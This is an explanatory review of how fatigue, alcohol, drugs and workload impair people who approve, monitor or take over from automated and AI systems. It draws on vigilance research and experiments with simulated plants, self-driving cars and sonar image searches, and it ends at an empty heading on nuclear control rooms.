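# Fatigue and impairment among people who oversee AI systems

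## How fatigue, alcohol, drugs and workload affect a person who supervises a machine

An overseer of an AI system is anyone whose job includes approving, monitoring or correcting what the system does. Examples include the safety driver in a self-driving car, the radiologist who reads a scan alongside software, the moderator who reviews an automated decision to delete a post, and the programmer who allows or refuses a command that a software agent proposes. Companies and regulators rely on overseers to catch the system's mistakes. Overseers can catch mistakes only while they are fit to notice them, but they work tired, overloaded, bored, and sometimes under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

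Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, the time of day, or long work on one task. Impairment is broader and covers any temporary loss of fitness for the work, whether from fatigue, alcohol, a drug, a medicine or an illness. Fitness for duty means being rested, sober and well enough to do a job safely. The term also refers to an employer's programme for checking this.

Psychologists studied the effects of fatigue, alcohol, drugs and workload long before there were AI systems to oversee, mostly in radar operators, pilots, drivers and laboratory volunteers. Much of that work also applies to people who oversee AI, because automation of any kind changes jobs in a similar way. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes how automation moved people from performing tasks to supervising them. It quotes the psychologist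 Lisanne Bainbridge on the two jobs this leaves for the human operator, monitoring and taking over.

### Three kinds of oversight

An approver must accept or reject each proposed action before it goes ahead. The system shows the approver every request, so there is no need to search for them. The hard part is judging the two-hundredth request as freshly as the first when nearly all of them have been fine.

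A monitor watches a running system and must notice problems without being told and step in. This means paying attention to one thing for a long time with almost nothing to respond to, then acting quickly, perhaps after an hour of doing nothing.

Other overseers respond only to requests for help. The clearest example is the remote assistant, who advises a self-driving vehicle from a distance when it sends a request, but does not drive it. The request alerts the assistant, who must be awake when it arrives and then make sense of a scene he or she has not been following.

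These demands roughly match a distinction that Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) draw in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Executive vigilance is the ability to pick out a rare critical signal from many harmless ones, which takes a decision each time. Arousal vigilance is the ability to respond fast to an occasional signal that always needs the same response. A monitor relies on executive vigilance. A remote assistant waiting for a call relies at first on arousal vigilance, and an approver has to make the decisions that executive vigilance involves but doesn't have to search for the signal. The match is loose, and many real jobs mix the roles, but it gives some reason to expect that a poor night's sleep will affect monitors, remote assistants and approvers differently.

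### Where fatigue comes from

*Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) distinguishes sleep deprivation (at least one whole night awake) from sleep restriction (too little sleep for several nights in a row). Sleep restriction is more common outside laboratories, and it can lower performance as much as one or two days without any sleep. Recovering from it takes several good nights, whereas one may be enough after a single night awake.

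People have trouble noticing how much restricted sleep impairs them. In one experiment that Kayser and colleagues review, people limited to four or six hours of sleep a night rated themselves sleepier at first, but after that their ratings barely rose while their test scores kept falling. People also often do not notice their own microsleeps, which are lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds.

Time of day affects alertness separately from sleep. According to Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011), in *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?*, the body clock makes people sleepiest between about 3 and 7 in the morning and again between 1 and 4 in the afternoon, and most alert from 9 to 11 in the morning and 9 to 11 at night. Someone who got up at six can therefore feel fine at ten in the evening and much worse a few hours later. Night workers have to work during the sleepiest morning hours,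 and the same clock, set by daylight, keeps them from sleeping well during the day.

Performance also declines the longer a person works on one task, and this effect, called time on task, interacts with the other sources of fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a key as fast as possible whenever a signal appears, at random intervals, on a screen. *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* summarizes two decades of results from this task. Sleep-deprived people respond more slowly overall, have more lapses (responses that take longer than half a second), and more often press the key when they should not. Their performance also drops faster within each sitting, and the effect of hours awake depends on where the body clock stands. The faster drop within a sitting is perhaps the most practical finding for people who monitor machines, because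 a shift pattern that works when they are rested may keep them on task too long after a bad night.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines on their screens. In his laboratory version of the job, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank white face in regular steps, like a clock hand, and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich and colleagues recount.

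Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. It usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the decline occurring in the first 15, according to earlier work summarized in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner in harder tasks. The smooth curve of decline is an average over many people, and individuals seldom follow it closely.

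Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching for rare signals as time passes. Overload theories hold that the task is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. In support of this, performance declines more steeply when signals are harder to distinguish, and lost sleep makes performance worse, especially when the task is demanding. Underload theories hold that the work is so dull that attention drifts. In support of this, people report more mind-wandering as a task goes on, and in some experiments a more varied or engaging task improved performance. Other theories don't assume a resource that runs out. One of these, the opportunity-cost account, holds that people continually and unconsciously weigh what they gain by staying on the task against what else their minds could be doing.

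Overload and boredom can both impair a monitor's performance. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance declined under low and high mental load and held steady at a middle level. They add that this result does not always replicate, so it is too unreliable a basis for setting staffing levels. It is still a reason for caution about giving a bored monitor six systems to watch instead of one, which may relieve the boredom but cause overload.

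The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected that the decrement is largely an artefact of the laboratory, produced by forcing people to watch something that does not matter to them. His objection has some support, since researchers found no loss of sensitivity over time among people inspecting mammograms, where a missed signal could be a missed cancer. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines also occur outside the laboratory, in studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. It is less certain whether they occur in desk work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that many laboratory tasks are boring and light, and cautions against assuming that their results hold in an office. But some office jobs are similar to Mackworth's clock task. Network security analysts sift long lists of alerts, most of them false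 alarms, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous.

Rest breaks at least partly reverse the decline in performance, and people do better when they control how fast items arrive. Rewards help only briefly.

### Trusting the machine too much

An overseer who is rested, sober and interested can still fail by relying too much on a system that is usually right. One form of this is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation when other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a clerk might approve a payment because software rated it as safe, giving too little weight to an account number on the same screen that does not match the invoice. Another form is complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because of its good record. A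 complacent clerk would not compare the numbers at all, because the software has been right for months.

Complacency is an understandable response to a reliable system. If a system errs once in a thousand actions, an overseer who checks every action will make 999 checks that change nothing, and the opportunity-cost account predicts that they will put less effort into checking. Somon and colleagues link complacency to highly reliable systems, so improving a system can make its overseer less effective. They group complacency with lost vigilance, poorer decisions and a weaker grasp of what the system is doing, and call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who has lost track of the system's state also takes over badly when they need to intervene.

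### Hours awake and blood alcohol

Most countries have a legal alcohol limit for drivers, but none has a roadside test for tiredness, so researchers have tried to express lost sleep in units of alcohol. The best-known attempt, *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997), measured hand-eye coordination as people stayed awake and again as people drank, then matched the two declines. After 17 hours awake, performance had fallen to the level seen at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and after 24 hours to the level at 0.10%. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, gives the same figures in its training for nurses and notes for comparison that the American limit for driving is 0.08%.

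The older result came from one test of coordination, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, so later experiments used more tests. Lamond and Dawson (1999), in *Quantifying the performance impairment associated with fatigue*, kept 22 young adults awake for 28 hours, gave them a range of tasks and added a placebo condition. Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of measures of fatigue*, gave 20 long-haul truck drivers and 19 other people eight tests, including Mackworth's clock, once during 28 hours awake and once while drinking to a blood alcohol concentration of up to 0.1%. On most tests, people awake for 17 to 19 hours were about as impaired as they were at 0.05%. After about another hour awake, their impairment matched that at 0.1%, well short of the 24 hours in the older result.

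The comparison between 17 hours awake and a blood alcohol level of 0.05% holds for only some of the eight tests. Staying awake especially impaired passive watching but had no effect on visual search or logical reasoning. Alcohol made people markedly less accurate at both. This evidence suggests that sleep loss is a greater concern for someone monitoring a system than for someone reasoning through a proposal before approving it, though short laboratory puzzles are a poor substitute for a working night of approvals.

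The design also doesn't separate the effect of long hours awake from the effect of time of day. Williamson and colleagues gave the alcohol between 8 a.m. and noon, but the long hours awake fell at night, when the body clock lowers performance anyway. Time of day can't be the whole explanation, since performance fell to the 0.05% blood alcohol level between about 10:30 p.m. and just after midnight, hours before the body clock reaches its low point. The experiment also didn't measure accidents, so the link from slower responses to more crashes is an inference from alcohol's effects on driving.

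The most serious criticism is statistical. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) argued in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* that earlier comparisons had measured change with the wrong statistic and had neglected practice, which improves scores as people repeat a test. Maruff, Falleti and colleagues (2005) showed in *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance* how much the statistic matters. Scores vary more as people get tired or drunk, so part of any gap between two averages could be chance. When the researchers allowed for that variation in the reaction times of 40 adults, the impairment after 24 hours awake matched only that at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. It looked much worse than the impairment at 0.08% when they used simple percentage changes from the same data.

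By the most cautious analysis, a full night awake impairs a person as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and by the others, as much as 0.10% or more. Even 0.05% is the legal limit for drivers in many countries. When a tired person reaches that level of impairment is much less certain than the official advice suggests.

### What different drugs do to attention

Alcohol impairs sustained attention more at higher doses. In *Alcohol calibration of tests measuring skills related to car driving*, reaction times on the psychomotor vigilance task worsened by 0.29 standard deviations at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% and by 0.70 at 0.08%. Impairment can continue after the alcohol has left the blood. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes an experiment in which young pilots who drank heavily in the evening still flew a simulator worse more than 14 hours later, with no alcohol left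 in their blood. Short sleep also makes alcohol more sedating. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* reports that after five nights of five hours in bed, a given dose made people as drowsy as twice that dose did after eight-hour nights.

Cannabis also impairs vigilance and reaction time, but the level in a person's blood is a poor guide to how impaired they are. In the trial *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*, regular users smoked as much as they liked and then drove a simulator. They drove worse than the placebo group and did not fully recover until four and a half hours after smoking. Many misjudged their own impairment, especially at 90 minutes, and the concentration of THC (the main intoxicating compound) in their blood did not correlate with how they drove. The effects of swallowed cannabis often last longer. Sedatives directly make people sleepier.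 Fifteen healthy adults who took a benzodiazepine, a common type of tranquilliser, kept their eyes closed more during a monotonous simulated night drive, according to a table in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, though this is weak evidence for such widely used medicines. Stimulants such as caffeine and the prescription drug modafinil offset some of the effects of lost sleep, but Tewari and colleagues warn that caffeine can disrupt the next chance to sleep. Too much arousal also impairs attention, as too little does.

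### Lost ability and lost willingness to object

An overseer may let bad actions through because they can't tell them from good ones, or because they rarely object even when they can. The share of bad actions caught doesn't distinguish between these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) raises this problem with vigilance research in general and recommends signal detection theory, which uses two rates: how often a person stops bad actions, and how often the same person wrongly stops good ones.

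The theory assumes that every action leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious an action must look before the reviewer stops it. It is zero for a reviewer with no leaning, and positive for one who leans towards yes. If z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, then

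d' = z(bad actions stopped) − z(good actions stopped)

c = −½ × [z(bad actions stopped) + z(good actions stopped)]

The table compares three invented reviewers. The fresh one stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28, d' is 2.56 and c is 0. The other two reviewers' values are calculated the same way. The last two columns assume 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad.

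| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | d' | c | Bad actions let through | Good actions stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Tired | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 307 |
| Habitual approver | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5 | 5 |

Of the three reviewers, the habitual approver lets the most bad actions through. This person can tell good actions from bad exactly as well as the fresh reviewer, but objects only when an action looks flagrantly bad. The tired reviewer is not biased toward approving or objecting, but has lost the ability to tell good actions from bad.

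Telling the tired reviewer to be stricter would be a mistake, because with a d' of 1.0, catching 90% of bad actions again would mean stopping about 61% of the good ones. Sleep, a break, a clearer display, or a different reviewer could help. Sleep won't help the habitual approver, who needs a reason to object: fewer trivial requests, feedback on what got through, and a boss who doesn't punish delay. If these changes brought c back to zero, the same person would immediately stop 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones.

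Whether it should come all the way back depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The habitual approver lets through four more bad actions than the fresh reviewer but stops 94 fewer good ones. Unless a bad action is more than about 24 times as harmful as a needless stop, the habitual approver does the better job. Deleting a database is far more harmful than that, but badly formatting a file probably isn't.

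Real overseers also have lapses of attention, which the table leaves out. If the fresh reviewer stops looking half the time and approves those actions unseen, the overall rates become 45% and 5%, which gives a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.9. These figures suggest that the reviewer has become less able to tell good actions from bad and more inclined to approve, even though they judged the actions they looked at as well as before. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one analysis of the vigilance decrement found lower sensitivity, a greater reluctance to respond and more lapses, and that later studies confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses. To find out which problem an overseer has, an employer must also know which actions were bad, but in ordinary work nobody counts the bad actions that were approved. One way to find out is to slip in test cases with known answers.

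### Measures of fitness for duty

Employers have a fairly standard set of tools for keeping unfit people away from dangerous work:

- Hiring tests check for drugs before a person starts the job, and have no bearing on that person's state on a later night.
- Random tests pick workers by chance, without any suspicion, and work mainly by deterrence.
- Reasonable-suspicion tests follow when a supervisor has seen signs of impairment, such as slurred speech.
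- Post-incident tests come after an accident or serious error and help to establish its cause.
- Pre-shift declarations require workers to state that they are rested, sober and well.
- Readiness tests measure alertness for a few minutes before or during a shift, whatever has lowered it.
- Limits on hours cap the length of shifts and set minimum rest between them.
- Fatigue reporting lets workers say that they are too tired to go on, ideally without losing pay or standing.
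- Observation by supervisors depends on a trained person seeing the worker, in the same room or on a screen.

Declarations and fatigue reports rely on people knowing their own state, and the evidence that they do is poor for short sleep, cannabis and alcohol. Volunteers in *Discrepancy between self-reported intoxication and psychomotor vigilance task performance after alcohol intake* (2026) were still impaired 100 minutes after drinking, when their average breath alcohol had dropped below Japan's legal limit. How drunk they felt did not reliably match how they performed. Drug tests do not rely on self-knowledge, but someone who tests positive may still be fit to work. Traces of cannabis can remain detectable for days or weeks, while the impairment lasts for hours, according to *Cannabis, Impaired Driving, and Road Safety*. Drug tests also cannot detect a missed night's sleep.

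Readiness tests look better suited to overseers, because they measure alertness itself. Kayser and colleagues note that lapses can come from boredom, distraction or heavy load as well as from lost sleep. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to isolate fatigue, but less of one for an employer who wants to know whether somebody is alert. Timing is the bigger weakness. Half of the vigilance decrement occurs in the first 15 minutes of watching, so a monitor who passes a test at the start of a shift may soon be well below that level. The tests also can't identify an approver who is alert but has stopped reading the requests.

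## Experiments with tired or intoxicated people supervising automation

Most of the volunteers in the research described so far did a task themselves, such as pressing the key, watching the clock or driving the simulator. An overseer shares the work with a machine. This might help a tired person by taking over work they can no longer do well, or it might make them more likely to fall asleep by removing work that would have kept them awake.

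A fair test of these predictions needs both rested and tired people, with each group working with and without automation. Only a handful of researchers have studied impaired people supervising automation, and most of them left out at least one of these four combinations.

### A simulated plant at four in the morning

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology trained 32 engineering students, aged 19 to 32, to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept the oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in a cabin at safe levels. The system ran automatically until a part failed, for instance when a valve leaked. Then an alarm came on, and the student had to work out the cause, order the matching repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. The students also had two minor tasks, entering the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that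 appeared about twice a minute.

For part of each session, the students had a diagnostic aid that named the fault. For half of them, it also carried out every step of the response once they had confirmed it, so their role was to approve. All the students could verify a diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges and graphs, which stayed on screen for ten seconds at a time. The psychologists warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnosis before starting a repair.

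Each student worked one session in the daytime (10 a.m. to 2 p.m.) and another, a week earlier or later, from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Both sessions had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid worked only in the second, third and fourth. Over the two sessions it gave 36 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one at the end of its last block. Half the students encountered this error in the daytime and half at night.

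The psychologists found that students checked more when tired at night than in the daytime, although earlier research had suggested that tired operators save effort by looking at less information. Tired students took 22.7 seconds on average before they ordered a repair, against 19.6 seconds in the daytime, and opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis, against 92%. When the aid erred, 7 of the 16 students who met the error in the daytime followed its advice, compared with 1 of the 16 who met it at night. The seven had mostly not checked properly, opening 61.5% of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who caught the error in the daytime opened all of them.

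The gap between seven and one is large, but it rests on one decision by each of 32 people. If tiredness made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 4% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If one student in each group had decided differently, making the counts six and two, that chance would be about 22%. The checking times and the share of readings opened are firmer evidence because they draw on every student and many faults.

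The psychologists explain the extra care with a theory called compensatory control, according to which tired people put in more effort to protect what they regard as their main task and neglect lesser ones. Consistent with this, the students rated their effort higher at night. They also clicked on the icon increasingly slowly during the night session, even with the aid, whereas in the daytime the aid had made them faster at it. Someone who measured only fault-finding would have concluded that a night without sleep did little harm.

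The effect of losing the aid depended on how much it had been doing. Students whose aid carried out the whole response found faults as quickly at night as in the daytime, but were considerably slower at night in the fifth block, when they had to work alone again. Students whose aid only named the fault were somewhat slower at night at first, then caught up, and had no more trouble at night than in the daytime once the aid was removed. This pattern has borderline statistical support, but it fits the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who leave more of a task to automation are less ready to do it themselves.

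The students were paid volunteers tested on a single night, an alarm sounded for every fault, and the psychologists had told them to check the aid. The unaided blocks came first and last, so time on task confounds the comparison between aided and unaided work. The psychologists also suggest that the students may have looked through the gauges to stay awake, and that the extra checking might therefore appear only in jobs quiet enough to leave time for it.

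In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator to test whether the time of day alone would produce the extra care that the Berlin team (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) had seen. Their 49 volunteers worked at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without staying up all night. The early group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, most clearly before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to verify that diagnosis than they had taken to verify a correct one, while the afternoon group verified both to the same extent.

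The extra steps did not help them. The volunteers made the correct repair 89% of the time with good advice and 17% with bad advice, with no reliable difference between the early and late groups. On a later fault, with no advice, 66% of repairs were correct. Training may explain the contrast with Berlin, where the students practised for four hours and then passed a test. The American volunteers trained for an hour at most, so they may not have been able to interpret the gauges they opened.

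Clegg and colleagues also had 47 volunteers do four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio messages and watching some indicators. Performance on the first three did not differ reliably between 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. But volunteers noticed a red light coming on only 64% of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m., and this gap appeared only when the tracking was hardest. Earlier volunteers had rated the indicators boring and unimportant. The red light was one of several signals, and the others showed no such drop, so the size of this one may be partly due to chance.

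### Sitting in a car that drives itself

Unlike the people in the plant simulator, who always had something to do, someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car may have almost nothing to do. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects people who have slept as they usually do, in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*. Their 59 volunteers, who averaged about six hours of sleep a night according to wrist monitors, came to a NASA laboratory in the daytime. Each of them drove a simulated car by hand for about 48 minutes on a flat, monotonous country road and supervised the same car for 48 minutes while it drove itself, in random order. While supervising, they kept both hands on the wheel and watched the road. In both drives, they pressed a button when they saw a road sign.

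Electrodes near the eyes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which occur as a person passes from waking to sleep. After each drive, the volunteers rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and took a five-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance task. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different people, and the last group listened to music they chose. Each cell of the table lists the average for supervising, followed by the average for driving by hand.

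| Measure | First group | Second group | Group with music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Sleepiness rating | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| Reaction time (milliseconds) | 318 / 302 | 294 / 273 | 265 / 263 |
| Lapses of attention | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |

The differences in eye movements are substantial, between 0.68 and 1.05 standard deviations. Reaction times are weaker evidence because only nine people in the first group contributed results. The difference in average reaction speed could be chance, though the difference in lapses probably isn't. Music removed the gaps in reaction time and lapses, but people still drifted towards sleep and felt sleepier when the car did the driving.

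The same people did both drives on the same day, so they were equally short of sleep for each. Driving seems to have masked their sleepiness, which showed when they supervised. In the second group, people who habitually slept less had more of these eye movements while supervising, but the link was too weak to rely on in the first group and absent in the group with music. Flynn-Evans and colleagues compare the slowing of reactions to the effect of a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, a comparison open to the same statistical doubts as other conversions of tiredness into alcohol levels.

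A more important limit is that the simulated car never needed anyone to take over, so the experiment did not test whether the drowsy supervisors would have failed to act. Many volunteers also showed signs of falling asleep when they drove by hand.

A person with something else to do may stay more alert. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving*, Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues (2018) let 64 people use their own smartphones during one or two hours of simulated automated driving. The participants readily used their phones, and the length of the drive did not influence how they took over. But a phone takes the driver's eyes off the road, so using one is suitable only in a car that can be relied on to alert the driver in time to take over.

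### Steady detection and misplaced confidence

People trained for a task may cope with sleep loss differently from students and ordinary drivers. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recruited military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats, and analysed results from 36 of them. During about 24 hours without sleep, caffeine or nicotine, each searched four sets of images, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day.

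In three of the four sessions, software circled objects that might be targets. It missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, much as equipment in service does, but the researchers withhold the exact rates. Operators accepted or rejected each circle, marked any other targets, and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Each operator did one session without the software, on the first morning or in the evening, while still alert.

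By the last session the operators rated their sleepiness at 8 out of 9, up from 4 at the start, but their detection barely changed. With the software, they found 79% of the main targets when alert, 80.5% after midnight and 78% the next morning. They accepted 27% of the software's false circles when alert and 23% at the end, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average time to finish fell from 103 minutes to 73.

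The operators' false alarm rate fell from 82% to 73%. Both figures look very high, partly because of the scoring. The researchers counted a correct rejection only when an operator identified another type of target or rejected a wrong circle, so correctly passing over long stretches of empty seabed did not count.

Operators' judgement of their own work, which psychologists call metacognition, did get worse. The researchers' measure is, in effect, the probability that an operator was more confident about a randomly chosen correct call than about a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish correct calls from false alarms, and a value of 1 would mean that the operator was always more confident about the correct calls. The average fell from 0.75 in the alert session to 0.70 in the last session. Confidence in correct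 calls stayed near 3.6 out of 5, but confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

The decline is modest, and the evidence for it is only moderate on the researchers' own scale. It could still do damage, because the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object. Any organisation that gives doubtful cases a second look has the same weakness, because its tired staff may find as much as ever but flag fewer of their own mistakes.

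Trust in the software fell too, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the operators kept accepting and rejecting its circles much as before. Asking overseers at the end of a night how much they trust a system would therefore be a poor way to tell whether they had changed how they use it.

Smith and colleagues do not credit the software with the steady detection. Alert operators found about the same share of targets with it (79.4%) as without it (78.7%), and the experiment did not test tired operators without it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, operators kept up their performance through the night without any software. Expertise and practice are more likely explanations. Practice also makes the findings on confidence and trust harder to interpret, because the most tired session was always the last. The operators' trust may have fallen partly because they had spent hours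 rejecting the software's incorrect circles.

### Alcohol and other drugs

In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the driver may attend to other things, but has to take over when the system reaches its limits. People who misunderstand their role in an automated car might feel free to drink before they get in. Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) ran their experiment partly because of this concern, and noted in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* that earlier researchers had ignored alcohol when studying takeovers.

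Researchers tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator, with a placebo and at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05% and 0.08%. A simple side task kept the drivers' attention off the road until they had to take control. At 0.08%, they took significantly longer to re-engage, and several aspects of both their steering and their speed control were worse. At 0.05%, a few measures looked worse, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

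An experiment with 36 people can easily miss a small effect, so the result at 0.05% doesn't show that supervising at that level is safe. According to MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, a registry entry that appears to describe this experiment, it accepted only moderate drinkers, who had at least one drink a month and at most 14 a week, and excluded people at risk of alcohol abuse. The researchers also didn't test drivers who had to notice a fault without a prompt. Alcohol impairs sustained attention, so those drivers would probably do worse.

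This seems to be nearly all the direct evidence on alcohol and automation. There appear to be no experiments in which people supervised an automated system after taking cannabis, sedating medicines or stimulants, so the effects can only be inferred from studies of people who drove by hand or took short attention tests. Sedatives would presumably worsen the drowsiness that people supervising a self-driving car already show. The effects of stimulants are harder to predict. They might keep a supervisor awake through a dull hour, but it is unclear whether they would also help the supervisor spot a wrong recommendation.

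The sleep-deprived students in Berlin were cautious, but their behavior is a poor guide to how intoxicated overseers would act. To compensate for impairment, people have to notice it and care about it. Drinkers and cannabis users often misjudge how impaired they are, so an employer has little reason to expect them to check the machine more carefully.

### When automation protects and when it exposes

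The results from the plant and the car conflict less than they seem to, because a tired person's performance depends heavily on what work the automation leaves them. Students using the diagnostic aid no longer had to search for causes, but they still had enough checking to do to keep them occupied. The self-driving car did nearly everything, so its supervisor was left to watch.

Demanding work can help a tired person keep performing well. Wong, Pradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, kept nine people awake for 28 hours and had them catch a moving spacecraft with a simulated robotic arm every few hours. They controlled the arm by hand, with no automation to supervise. Their work with the arm improved during the night while their performance on the psychomotor vigilance task worsened. Learning explains much of the improvement,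 since nearly all the change over time disappeared once the researchers accounted for practice. Still, a supervisor could not have told how tired these people were from their work with the arm alone.

Clegg and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier experiments that supports the same conclusion. Lost sleep harmed performance on complex tasks considerably less than on simple reaction and vigilance tasks, and the harm was about three times as great at night as in the daytime. Automation often replaces a complex task with a simple one, leaving the overseer with the kind of work that lost sleep harms most. This is the strongest reason to fear that automation makes night workers more vulnerable to the effects of fatigue.

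Being busy doesn't by itself stop tired people from missing warnings, though. The volunteers who missed the red light at 5 a.m. did so when they had the most to do. Tired people seem to put their remaining effort into whatever they think matters most, so they may not notice a small warning at the edge of a crowded screen. A loud or conspicuous alarm solves this problem only for faults that the machine can detect, which don't include its own wrong advice. In the Berlin experiment, the alarm correctly signalled that something had broken, but the aid named the wrong part, and people could discover the error only by checking the gauges.

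Automation protects tired overseers' performance only while it is working. If they have to take over when a system fails at night, there is some reason to choose an aid that leaves them part of the routine work, even though they will be a little slower while it is running. If the system can safely stop and wait for a fresh person, a more automated aid seems better.

Designers can also make the machine adapt to the operator, for instance by easing the task when the operator makes more errors. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, Honn, Morris and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this idea on 26 adults, half of whom stayed awake for 62 hours. The volunteers had to press the key that matched an arrow on the screen, but switch to the other key if a second arrow appeared pointing the other way. The later the second arrow appeared, the harder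 it was to switch.

After every trial with a second arrow, the program adjusted that delay. In one version, a correct response lengthened it by 2 milliseconds and an error shortened it by 50. These changes cancel out when a person makes one error for every 25 correct responses, an error rate of about 4%. In the other version, both steps were 50 milliseconds, so they cancelled out at an error rate of 50%. Rested people stayed close to the intended rate in both versions. Sleep-deprived people stayed at 50% in the second version but made errors more than 4% of the time in the first.

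A likely reason is that some errors don't depend on how hard the task is. If a person's attention lapses on one trial in ten, making the task easier won't bring the error rate down to 4%, though a target of 50% can still be reached. Honn and colleagues conclude that designers can't yet count on adaptive systems to offset lost sleep. The problem is worst in the jobs that would need such a system, where errors have to be rare.

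### From plants and cars to written proposals

None of these researchers asked people to approve written proposals, such as a payment, a change to a program or a command that a software agent is about to run. The closest tasks were those of the students who confirmed a repair plan and the naval operators who accepted or rejected circles. A night without sleep did not make either group accept more wrong suggestions. This evidence is thin, but it adds to the signs that one bad night impairs people who approve proposals less than people who monitor systems.

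The same experiments give more cause for worry about rested approvers. Seven of sixteen alert students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis after only 36 correct ones, even though they had been warned to check. Someone who approves a software agent's actions could see 36 good proposals in a morning.

Tiredness might also impair an approver more than it impaired the students in the simulator. Those students could detect a wrong diagnosis by opening every gauge in a fixed set, whereas someone approving a written proposal has to think of what could be wrong with it, and perhaps notice that it differs from a long run of similar requests. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes work at Washington State University suggesting that sleep-deprived people find it difficult to adapt to the unexpected. The researchers had surgeons and soldiers in mind, and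 their volunteers did not supervise automation, but an approver who meets an unusual request among routine ones has to adapt in a similar way.

The students also got faster feedback than a payment approver might. When a repair was wrong, the plant's warning light stayed red, so they soon learned that the aid had been wrong. An approver who lets a fraudulent payment through may hear nothing for weeks, and until then has no reason to become more careful.

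The results on taking over control of a car apply least to AI oversight, because a second's delay can cause a crash on a motorway, while most people who approve an AI system's actions can take another minute to decide. But overseers who wait for occasional requests have long quiet stretches, like the people in the self-driving car, and may be half asleep when a request arrives.

The naval operators worked faster as the night went on and found as many targets as before, probably because of practice. Managers could easily misread this result, since faster approvals late in a shift could also mean that people have stopped reading the proposals. Decision times alone can't distinguish between these causes, but planting errors in some proposals could show whether people are still reading them.

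Compensating for tiredness takes effort, and no one in these experiments had to keep it up for long. The students and the naval operators each did so for a single night, knowing that researchers were watching. An approver on the fourth night shift of a week, whose system has been right for months, has less reason and less energy to make that effort. An experiment on this would need the same people to judge several hundred proposals over several weeks, both rested and tired, with and without a machine's recommendation, and nobody appears to have run one.

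## Nuclear control rooms and the rules on fitness for duty

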